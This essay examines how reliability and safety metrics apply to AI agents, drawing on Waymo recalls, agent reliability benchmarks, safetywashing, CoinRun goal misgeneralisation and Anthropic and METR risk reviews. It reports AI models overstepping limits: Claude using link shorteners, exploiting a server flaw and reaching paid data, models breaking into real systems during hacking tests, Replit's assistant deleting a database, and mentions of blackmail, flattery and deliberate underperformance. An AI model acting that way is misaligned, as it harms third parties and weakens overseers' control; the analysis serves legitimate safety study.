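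Those measures weaken Waymo's argument considerably. The crash statistics compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to allow the service. For a known fault, the right comparison is between Waymo's cars as they are and the same cars kept out of situations that trigger the fault. If the company can easily avoid stopped buses, the lives its cars save elsewhere don't justify continuing to drive past them.

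Other faults have since raised the same issue. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Days earlier, California had barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence for or against that hazard.

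According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for the fault involving closed construction zones. The cars could still carry passengers on other roads. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, limited to the hours when children were getting on and off buses.

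## Reliability scores for AI agents read as safety evidence

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Nobody has a record for them comparable to Waymo's count of injuries over 271 million miles of driving. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that no repository records agents' failures alongside how much work the agents did. People deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use therefore rely heavily on test scores, some of which measure reliability.

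### Four dimensions and 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

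Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. They grouped twelve metrics under four headings:

| Dimension | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat a task and compare the outcomes, the steps and the cost |
| Robustness | Divide accuracy under rewording, tool faults or changed formats by ordinary accuracy |
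| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is, then check whether it succeeded |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules in the transcript and grade their severity |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

The measure of consistent outcomes gives an agent a score of $(2p-1)^2$ on each task, where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeed. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so $p$ is 1 or 0 and it scores 1. The other succeeds in 60% of its runs at every task, so it scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

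An agent that is wrong or dangerous in the same way every time also scores 1. For example, a τ-bench agent could always make the correct change to the booking without ever checking a caller's identity. The benchmark grades only the final state of the database, so every run would succeed. If the agent also took the same steps at the same cost, coped with rewording and faults, and reported full confidence, its overall reliability would be 1. Yet anyone who guessed a booking reference could use the agent to change a stranger's flight. Rabanser and colleagues count a skipped identity check as a safety violation even when the caller turns out to be genuine. Their safety metric can therefore detect a hazard before it hurts anyone, unlike Waymo's injury count.

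### Accuracy, reliability and broken rules

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, which makes their behaviour vary more between runs. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded.

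The safety results improved much more clearly. On τ-bench, the newest leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and each company's most capable model followed them best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

The overall reliability score changed little while agents became much better at following the rules. The score could also make an agent look safer than it is, as with the agent that skips identity checks. These results come from two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the models to their tools, and newer models have come out since.

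### Two agents that score 0.95

The safety score uses the usual risk formula, with broken rules in place of accidents:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The second factor is the average severity of the violations that occur. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst counts.

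Suppose Agent A commits a low-severity violation in 20% of its tasks, and Agent B a high-severity one in 5%:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Severity | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Safety score** | **0.95** | **0.95** |
| Violations in 1,000 tasks | 200 low | 50 high |

The judging model is told to rate wrong outputs and recoverable mistakes as low severity, and destroying data or compromising a system as high. Agent A might leave 200 small errors for staff to correct, and Agent B might wipe 50 customer records. Most companies would choose A, but both agents score 0.95 because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. NOHARM, a medical study, counted a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one. With that ratio, each of B's violations would have a severity of 6 instead of 1, and B's score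 would drop to 0.70 while A's stayed the same.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averages conceal rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, adding safety to the average would give

$$\frac{3 \times 0.80 + 0.99}{4} \approx 0.85$$

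so a catastrophe in every hundred tasks would make the agent look more reliable. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

That is sensible, but the safety score is itself an average, and 0.99 looks reassuring on its own. A limit on the number of high-severity violations would be a better constraint, and the study does report violations by severity. The difficulty is observing enough of them. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs. An agent with a 1% chance of a severe violation in each would get through all of them without one

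$$0.99^{130} \approx 27\%$$

of the time, even if the runs were independent. Repeated runs of one task are not, so the true evidence is weaker. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent runs with no severe violation.

The results also depend on the judging model, GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed. The researchers acknowledge that a judging model has reliability problems of its own.

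### What the study means by safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for limits on the harm an agent does while carrying out legitimate tasks. They leave out deliberate attacks and whether the agent shares its users' values. The judge checks a list of rules written for each benchmark. In the airline tasks, these cover unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and callers who talk the agent into breaking policy. An agent that did harm that the rules don't cover could keep a perfect score.

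The researchers warn against reading too much into their own metrics. They write that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while still "pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". They also worry that developers may optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, or that companies may treat a good score as enough reason to deploy an agent.

They are more optimistic about past incidents, and say their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind three well-known failures before release. This is plausible for Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, because a test for severe violations would check for such actions. It is less convincing for a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They propose to detect this problem partly through inconsistent answers, but a chatbot that gave everyone the same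 illegal advice would pass that check. Overconfidence would be a better sign, but testers would need to know the law to detect it.

### Counting unauthorised actions as failures

The reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie include more of safety in their definition of reliability. They say an AI system fails if it produces a wrong result or if it reaches a right one in an unacceptable way, such as by taking an unauthorised action, breaching privacy or using a tool unsafely. By this definition, the agent that never checks identities would fail on every call, even though every booking was correct. An agent that recognises it lacks the information to continue and asks a person for help would succeed.

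Treating an AI agent's reliability scores as safety evidence extends the older view that safety is reliability counted over dangerous failures. This approach is useful because engineers can apply statistics they already have, such as failure rates and tests of whether a repair worked. They also have to record exposure, meaning how much the system did. Pan and colleagues illustrate why exposure matters with test drivers' reports from California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left automated mode more times than Cruise's (224 versus 154), but fewer times per 1,000 miles (0.083 versus 0.120). Reports of AI agents going wrong usually don't include exposure.

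The approach depends on deciding beforehand what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues say so themselves: events such as an unsafe tool call should have a definition before anyone collects data. Let $L$ be the set of behaviours on the testers' list and $H$ the set of hazardous ones. The chance of hazardous behaviour then splits into two parts:

$$P(H) = P(H \cap L) + P(H \setminus L)$$

where $H \setminus L$ contains the hazards that nobody listed. Three thousand clean runs put a limit on the first term and leave the second unknown. In the California data, the listed event was leaving automated mode, and Pan and colleagues accept that this misses dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

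One of their examples shows how hard it is to complete the list. A maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, and a tester who checked only that the answer matched the document would record a success.

Pan and colleagues suggest several ways to extend the list, including adversarial tests, field reports and a version of failure modes and effects analysis adapted to AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) rejects that last method for AI, arguing that it suits hardware parts that break at random and covers only defects in single components. Pan and colleagues' version meets part of this objection because it also covers agents' memory, permissions and interactions. But it still starts from possible failures, so it can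 miss dangers that don't look like failures.

Restricting what an agent may do makes safety less dependent on a complete list of dangers. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent check on every action with outside effects, which blocks anything beyond the tools, targets and limits approved for the task. This resembles the reactor program that marks every variable as tripped until it confirms a normal reading. Because engineers list what is allowed, the check can stop dangers they did not foresee if those dangers involve something off the list. It does not stop a harmful use of an approved tool, such as sending a permitted refund to the wrong customer.

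NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Pan and colleagues use for its advice on organisation, lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. An organisation that follows the framework has to address both, even if it counts some of the same events under each.

### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

Even a test with "safety" in its name may largely measure something else. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety benchmarks followed general capability, meaning what a model can do when it performs well. Their title is a term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

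1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. With principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of those scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse.

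For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row below:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
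| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability, so a developer could improve its results on them simply by training a larger model. On others, more capable models did worse. For example, they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, even though they scored higher on knowledge of ethics.

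These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed. Two later studies did not repeat the 2024 method, but their results are similarly mixed. In the NOHARM study, general benchmarks predicted the safety of medical advice only moderately well. Rabanser and colleagues found that more capable agents broke fewer rules but showed no matching gain in consistency.

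A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer dangerous answers, their users are better off, whatever the cause. The correlation matters to someone who wants to know whether a company's safety work achieved anything that a larger model would not have, but much less to an airline that wants to know how often an agent will issue a wrong refund.

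In their agent study, Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability, which makes up a third of overall reliability, solely as 1 minus the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between this score and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a purer measure of calibration.

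To see the effect, take an agent with accuracy $a$ that states a confidence of exactly $a$ on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which tasks it will fail. Its predictability is

$$1 - a(1-a)$$

which is 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. The more accurate agent knows no more about its own mistakes, yet its overall reliability rises by 0.05. Accuracy can therefore push up a score that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of it. If anything, this strengthens their main finding, because reliability improved only slightly even with that help.

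### Hazards depend on the use

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the agent study, had earlier questioned whether anyone can test a model's safety in isolation. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they use the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so developers could guarantee that a model never writes phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

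Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also acknowledge exceptions to the argument, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Safety engineers warn that a system can cause accidental harm while doing what its makers intended. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, with a description of the conditions in which the system should work. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly calls for a hazard analysis that includes the setting, the people affected and the institutions around them. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to an international report on AI safety, lists confusing safety with model reliability among the field's basic mistakes.

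The same AI agent, with the same reliability score, can cause different amounts of harm depending on how it is deployed. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong record in 1% of tasks, and three companies each use it for 10,000 tasks. The first has staff approve every deletion, and they catch 95% of the mistakes, so it loses about five records. The second lets the agent act alone and loses about 100. The third also lets it act alone but keeps backups, so it loses only the time needed to restore the records. Rabanser and colleagues accept that deployment matters when they say that an agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

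Engineers in fields such as nuclear power already bring these details together in a safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The 1% error rate would be one piece of evidence in that argument, along with how well staff check deletions and whether the backups work.

### Testing a model that has countless uses

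The developer of a general-purpose model cannot analyse the hazards of every product that uses it, because there may be thousands. Khlaaf responds that safety engineers have never tried to certify a product for every conceivable use. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and she sees no reason to start with the harder task of assessing a model for every use.

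In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the system or its setting. He is discussing measures to make AI safer, but the same reasoning supports testing the model. A fault in a widely used model reaches every product built on it, much as a software fault reaches every channel of a protection system. Finding the fault once, before release, takes less work than having thousands of companies look for it separately, and many small companies would never look. People also use chatbots directly for purposes that no company has assessed.

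Aviation provides a precedent for this too, since the US regulator certifies engines separately from the aircraft that use them. Certification spares each aircraft maker from testing the engine from scratch and keeps engines that fail their tests out of all aircraft, but it does not show that any aircraft is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models is useful, but that safety has to cover much more. A model-level test is most useful to the companies that deploy a model when its developer reports how often each kind of violation occurred, in how many runs, and with which version and tools. An airline could then decide how heavily to weigh a wrong refund, and a hospital could do the same for a deleted record, which neither can do with a single score of 0.95.

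## Capability, robustness and alignment in AI

An airline's AI agent may pay a wrong refund because it misread the fare rules while trying to apply them. It may also have read the rules correctly and paid anyway, because its training rewarded it for keeping customers happy. A count of wrong refunds would not distinguish these failures, but improving the agent's ability to read the rules would fix only the first.

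AI researchers use three terms to describe this difference. A system's *capability* is what it can do when it performs well. Its *robustness* is how well it maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change. Its *alignment* is whether it pursues what its developers or users intend.

Capability, robustness and alignment correspond roughly to terms in software engineering. Reliability requires both capability and robustness, while alignment concerns whether the required function is the right one. A capable but misaligned AI system therefore resembles the braking logic in the 1993 Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw, which correctly implemented a flawed requirement.

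| | Pursues what the airline intends | Pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable** | Refunds exactly what the fare rules allow | Finds a way to refund everyone who complains |
| **Not capable** | Tries to apply the rules but misreads them | Tries to refund everyone but enters invalid booking codes, so no money moves |

The agent at the bottom right is unreliable but safe, though only until somebody improves it.

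### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early experiment that separated an agent's skill from its goal in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It learns by trial and error, with a reward of 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

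The researchers trained the agent on the ordinary version of the game, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but often left the coin behind.

When the agent missed the coin, the researchers counted a failure of capability if it had died or got stuck, and "goal misgeneralisation" if it had reached the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system has learned a goal that fits its training but not its developers' intention.

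The reward explains why the skill carried over to the new levels and the intended goal did not. Every training level had obstacles, so an agent that jumped badly kept losing its 10 points, and training corrected it. Running to the end cost nothing, because the coin was always there. Suppose that the coin is somewhere else in a share $q$ of the training levels, and that an agent which simply runs to the end misses it in a fraction $m$ of those. Compared with an equally skilful agent that goes for the coin, it loses on average

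$$10\,q\,m$$

points per level. If $q$ is zero, so is the loss, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. If $q$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 0.4, the loss is 0.4 points per level, which training can work on.

Placing the coin randomly in more of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to also collect coins that appeared anywhere else.

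The number of coins the agent collected would have been a poor guide to its goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels and compares the agent with a simple baseline agent, which got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, possibly because it avoided monsters, lava and dead ends. An agent running to the right evidently picks up many coins because they are in its way. In the 2021 experiment, which used a different baseline, the agent missed the coin less often than the baseline did, so it may have learned a little about coins.

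The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike the braking logic at Warsaw. The failure is closer to that of Ariane 5, whose inertial software worked as long as the rocket flew like an Ariane 4. Engineers could find the faulty conversion in Ariane's code afterwards, but a trained agent's goal is spread across the numbers adjusted during training, so no line of code contains an instruction to go right.

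Varying the coin's position also worked because the researchers already knew which two things coincided in training. A language model learns from so much text and so many tasks that nobody can list everything that coincides in them. The 2023 work tried to avoid this problem with an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward, and it reports that the agent generalised to the intended goal. However, CoinRun has only a few candidate goals, so it is an easy test of such a method.

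### Systematic and random errors

An agent that always runs past the coin makes a systematic error. Other errors come and go when the same model attempts the same task again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They ran most tasks at least 30 times per model and used a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

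Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers' measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

For example, suppose a model writes a piece of code, and each attempt scores 1 if the code fails a test and 0 if it passes. A model that fails every time has an average of 1 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that fails half the time has an average of 0.5, a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

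Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain some of this. The researchers therefore also compared longer-than-median attempts at each question with the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more random. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced the random share of errors for every model except Sonnet 4. It seems that erratic attempts tend to run long, rather than that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

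The results for model size were mixed:

| Setting | As the models got larger |
|---|---|
| Easy general-knowledge questions | Errors became rarer and more systematic |
| The hardest general-knowledge questions | Errors became rarer, and their random share stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| A toy task: following an algorithm step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface | Errors shrank and became more random |

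On the toy task, bias fell much faster than variance. Larger models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Averaging can reduce random errors in some settings. If a user averages $E$ answers to the same question, the variance falls to $1/E$ of its original value, while the bias stays the same. With a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.13. Averaging would not help the CoinRun agent, because all ten agents would run past the coin.

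Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to misbehave unpredictably, causing something like industrial accidents, more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. A large random share of errors is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it may seem to readers who find an erratic system less threatening than a determined one.

One reason is arithmetic. Score each run 1 if the model does something forbidden and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the chance of a 1. The squared bias is then $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

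$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p^2 + p(1-p)} = 1 - p$$

The rarer a kind of misbehaviour is, the more random it appears. A model that sabotaged its user's work in one run out of 100 would get a score of 0.99, even if it planned each act of sabotage carefully.

A real case gives a less extreme figure. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a highly capable Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If those runs count as repeats of one task, the failure rate $p$ is 0.21 and the error-incoherence is 0.79. The error-incoherence would be the same whether the model's steps within those nine runs were aimless or all served one purpose, because the measure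 compares outcomes between runs. Concern about misaligned systems is mainly about what happens within a run.

The measure also leaves out severity. In the programming tasks, every failed test counts the same, as every wrong answer does in an accuracy score. As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, averaging over repeated attempts is useless once an agent has acted, because an action in the world often cannot be reversed. Deleting a database is one example.

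The study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that making models larger probably will not by itself make them consistent on hard tasks. However, the models in the study are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Safety through limited capability

A model that pursues something harmful does no damage if it cannot carry it out. This is the AI counterpart of a system that is unreliable but safe. Three things have to happen for a misaligned model to cause harm:

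$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it} \mid \text{would succeed})$$

Alignment training is meant to reduce the first factor, and monitoring and access controls are meant to reduce the third. Limited capability keeps the second factor low without any intervention.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks from its own models, argues from all three factors that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection. Further claims cover how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether safeguards would catch them. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the worst kind, undiscovered misalignment that would affect a model's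 behaviour everywhere.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

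Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Relying on limited capability is reasonable as far as it goes. It is the easiest of the three factors to test, because an evaluator can give a model a difficult task and watch it fail, whereas nobody can observe a goal directly. The conclusion also holds whatever the model's goals are. It just doesn't hold for long, because a harmful plan usually takes many steps, and small improvements at each step multiply. Suppose that a plan has 50 steps, each of which must succeed:

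| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If the error rate falls from one step in 10 to one in 100, the whole plan becomes more than 100 times as likely to succeed. Real plans allow some recovery from mistakes, and their steps aren't equally hard, but the danger could still go from negligible to serious over one or two generations of models. Anthropic lists the possibility of such a sudden change among the limitations of its risk report.

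A weak AI model is harmless because of its limited capability, which its developer is working to increase. By contrast, a railway signal that turns red when it fails is safe because of its wiring, so making it more dependable does not make it more dangerous.

Anthropic had already used the same argument for earlier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, a conclusion that rested partly on what the models could not do. Anyone who relies on this argument has to make it again for each new model, with a smaller margin each time.

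The safety margin is also shrinking faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at the new one. Evaluators need to measure capability accurately to know how much margin remains, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, warns that this is getting harder. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would make the margin look wider than it was.

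### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that the company's models took on real websites and servers, during tests and in use by its own staff. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

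In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Even so, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Claude seems mostly to have been trying to finish the task, rather than pursuing a strange goal, and to have treated a barrier as one more obstacle. In Leveson's distinction between mission and constraints, the mission was right, but the constraint of respecting other people's restrictions was missing. A less capable agent would have got stuck at the fee or the missing token and reported that it could not continue, so its limited capability would have acted as an unplanned interlock.

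Anthropic considers two earlier sets of incidents significantly more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Like MCAS with its faulty sensor, the models acted on false information, although a careful human tester might have noticed that the targets looked real.

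How rare such behaviour appears depends heavily on the denominator:

| What Anthropic or the UK institute examined | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts in that search with possible signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Hacking exercises in Anthropic's first search, where Claude might have reached the internet | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
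| The UK institute's runs of Mythos 5, with internet access switched on | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models differ and because the first three rows count break-ins to other organisations' systems, while the last counts any action outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. Still, in most of the 481 million transcripts Claude had no opportunity to break into anything, so they provide no evidence of its restraint, just as miles driven without encountering a school bus provide no evidence of how Waymo's cars behave around one. The relevant safety measure is how often a model oversteps when it has the opportunity, and one in five is a poor result.

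Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes part of the company's response, a classifier outside the model. The classifier is a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If it detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is an interlock in the ordinary engineering sense. It can work without anyone knowing why the model acted as it did, but only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

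### Where the comparison with software fails

Software requirements are written down, so once somebody suspected the instruction to freeze the English reactor's controls, engineers could find it and rewrite it. Developers also give a language model written instructions, but its behaviour comes from training, and no document specifies what it has learned to pursue. The training may reward something other than what people want, and the model may learn something other than what the training rewards.

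| | What training rewards | What the model learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Not what people want | What training rewards | A chatbot earns a reward when users approve of its answers, and learns to flatter them |
| Wrongly learned goal | What people want | Something that coincided with it | An agent earns a reward for the coin, and learns to run to the end of the level |

The failure in the first row is close to a flawed requirement in ordinary software, but the second has no good counterpart. It differs from a coding error because the system may perform perfectly throughout training, and from a requirements error because the requirement was right. Developers can correct the first failure by changing the reward, but a better reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent, which needed more varied training levels.

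Hägele and colleagues make the same division within the systematic part of a model's error:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{spec}} + \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$$

The first term is the gap between the training objective and the intended one, and the second is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective. According to the paper, the first was probably negligible in its experiments, where every task had a clear right answer. It could dominate when the objective is badly chosen, because the second term and the variance both shrink as models become more capable.

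Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. A model with a $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ of 0.1, a $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ of 0.2 and a variance of 0.15 has a total error of $0.3^2 + 0.15 = 0.24$, of which 63% is random. A much more capable model with the same objective, a $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ of zero and a variance of 0.005 has a total error of $0.1^2 + 0.005 = 0.015$. This is one-sixteenth as large, but two-thirds of it comes from the wrong objective, and better training on that objective can't remove it. So the finding that errors on hard tasks are mostly random does not carry over to jobs whose success is difficult to define, such as giving good advice.

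The comparison also fails because an aligned system can still do harm. ChatGPT Health had no apparent aim of harming anyone when it underestimated the asthma attacks; it performed the right task badly. A system that does what its user intends is dangerous if the user wants to defraud someone, while one that does what its developer intends may refuse to help. "What its developers or users intend" can therefore mean two incompatible things, and neither is the same as avoiding harm to third parties. The comparison treats alignment as the equivalent of having the right requirement, but the right requirement would also have to protect people who are neither developers nor users.

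Unreliability can also cause harm. When a chatbot breaks off in the middle of an answer, the user can ask again. But if an agent paying 500 suppliers crashes after the 300th and has kept no record of its progress, it will pay 300 suppliers twice when staff restart it. An agent that moves customer records to a new system and sometimes skips the check before deleting the originals will eventually lose some. Such agents are more like flight controls than railway signals, because stopping halfway is worse than either finishing or never starting.

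Mistakes also build up over a long task. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates from step to step unless something corrects it. An agent that makes a small wrong change at step 10 works from the changed files at step 11. Saving progress, making actions reversible where possible, and having the agent ask before taking irreversible ones can help protect against both mistakes and misaligned actions.

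### The case that capability brings safety

Many AI developers hope that more capable models will be safer because they better understand what people mean. If an office manager asks an agent to "clear out the old project files", a weak model may delete everything older than a year, including contracts. A more capable one would work out which files she still needs, or ask her. A system that could act on what people would have wanted, even when their instructions differed, would remove a class of hazards. At the English reactor, it might have opened the cooling water valve despite the instruction to freeze everything.

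Some good evidence suggests that more capable models behave more safely. Rabanser and colleagues found that more capable agents broke fewer of an airline's rules. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's failure rate in one set of tests as 0.8%, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where the evaluators had written the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also notes substantial progress on tests in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail.

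It is less clear that capability caused the improvement. Developers train each new model to avoid the failures of the last one, so a better result may come from that training. Comparing successive commercial models cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of safety training. An experiment could do so by giving a weak and a strong model the same safety training.

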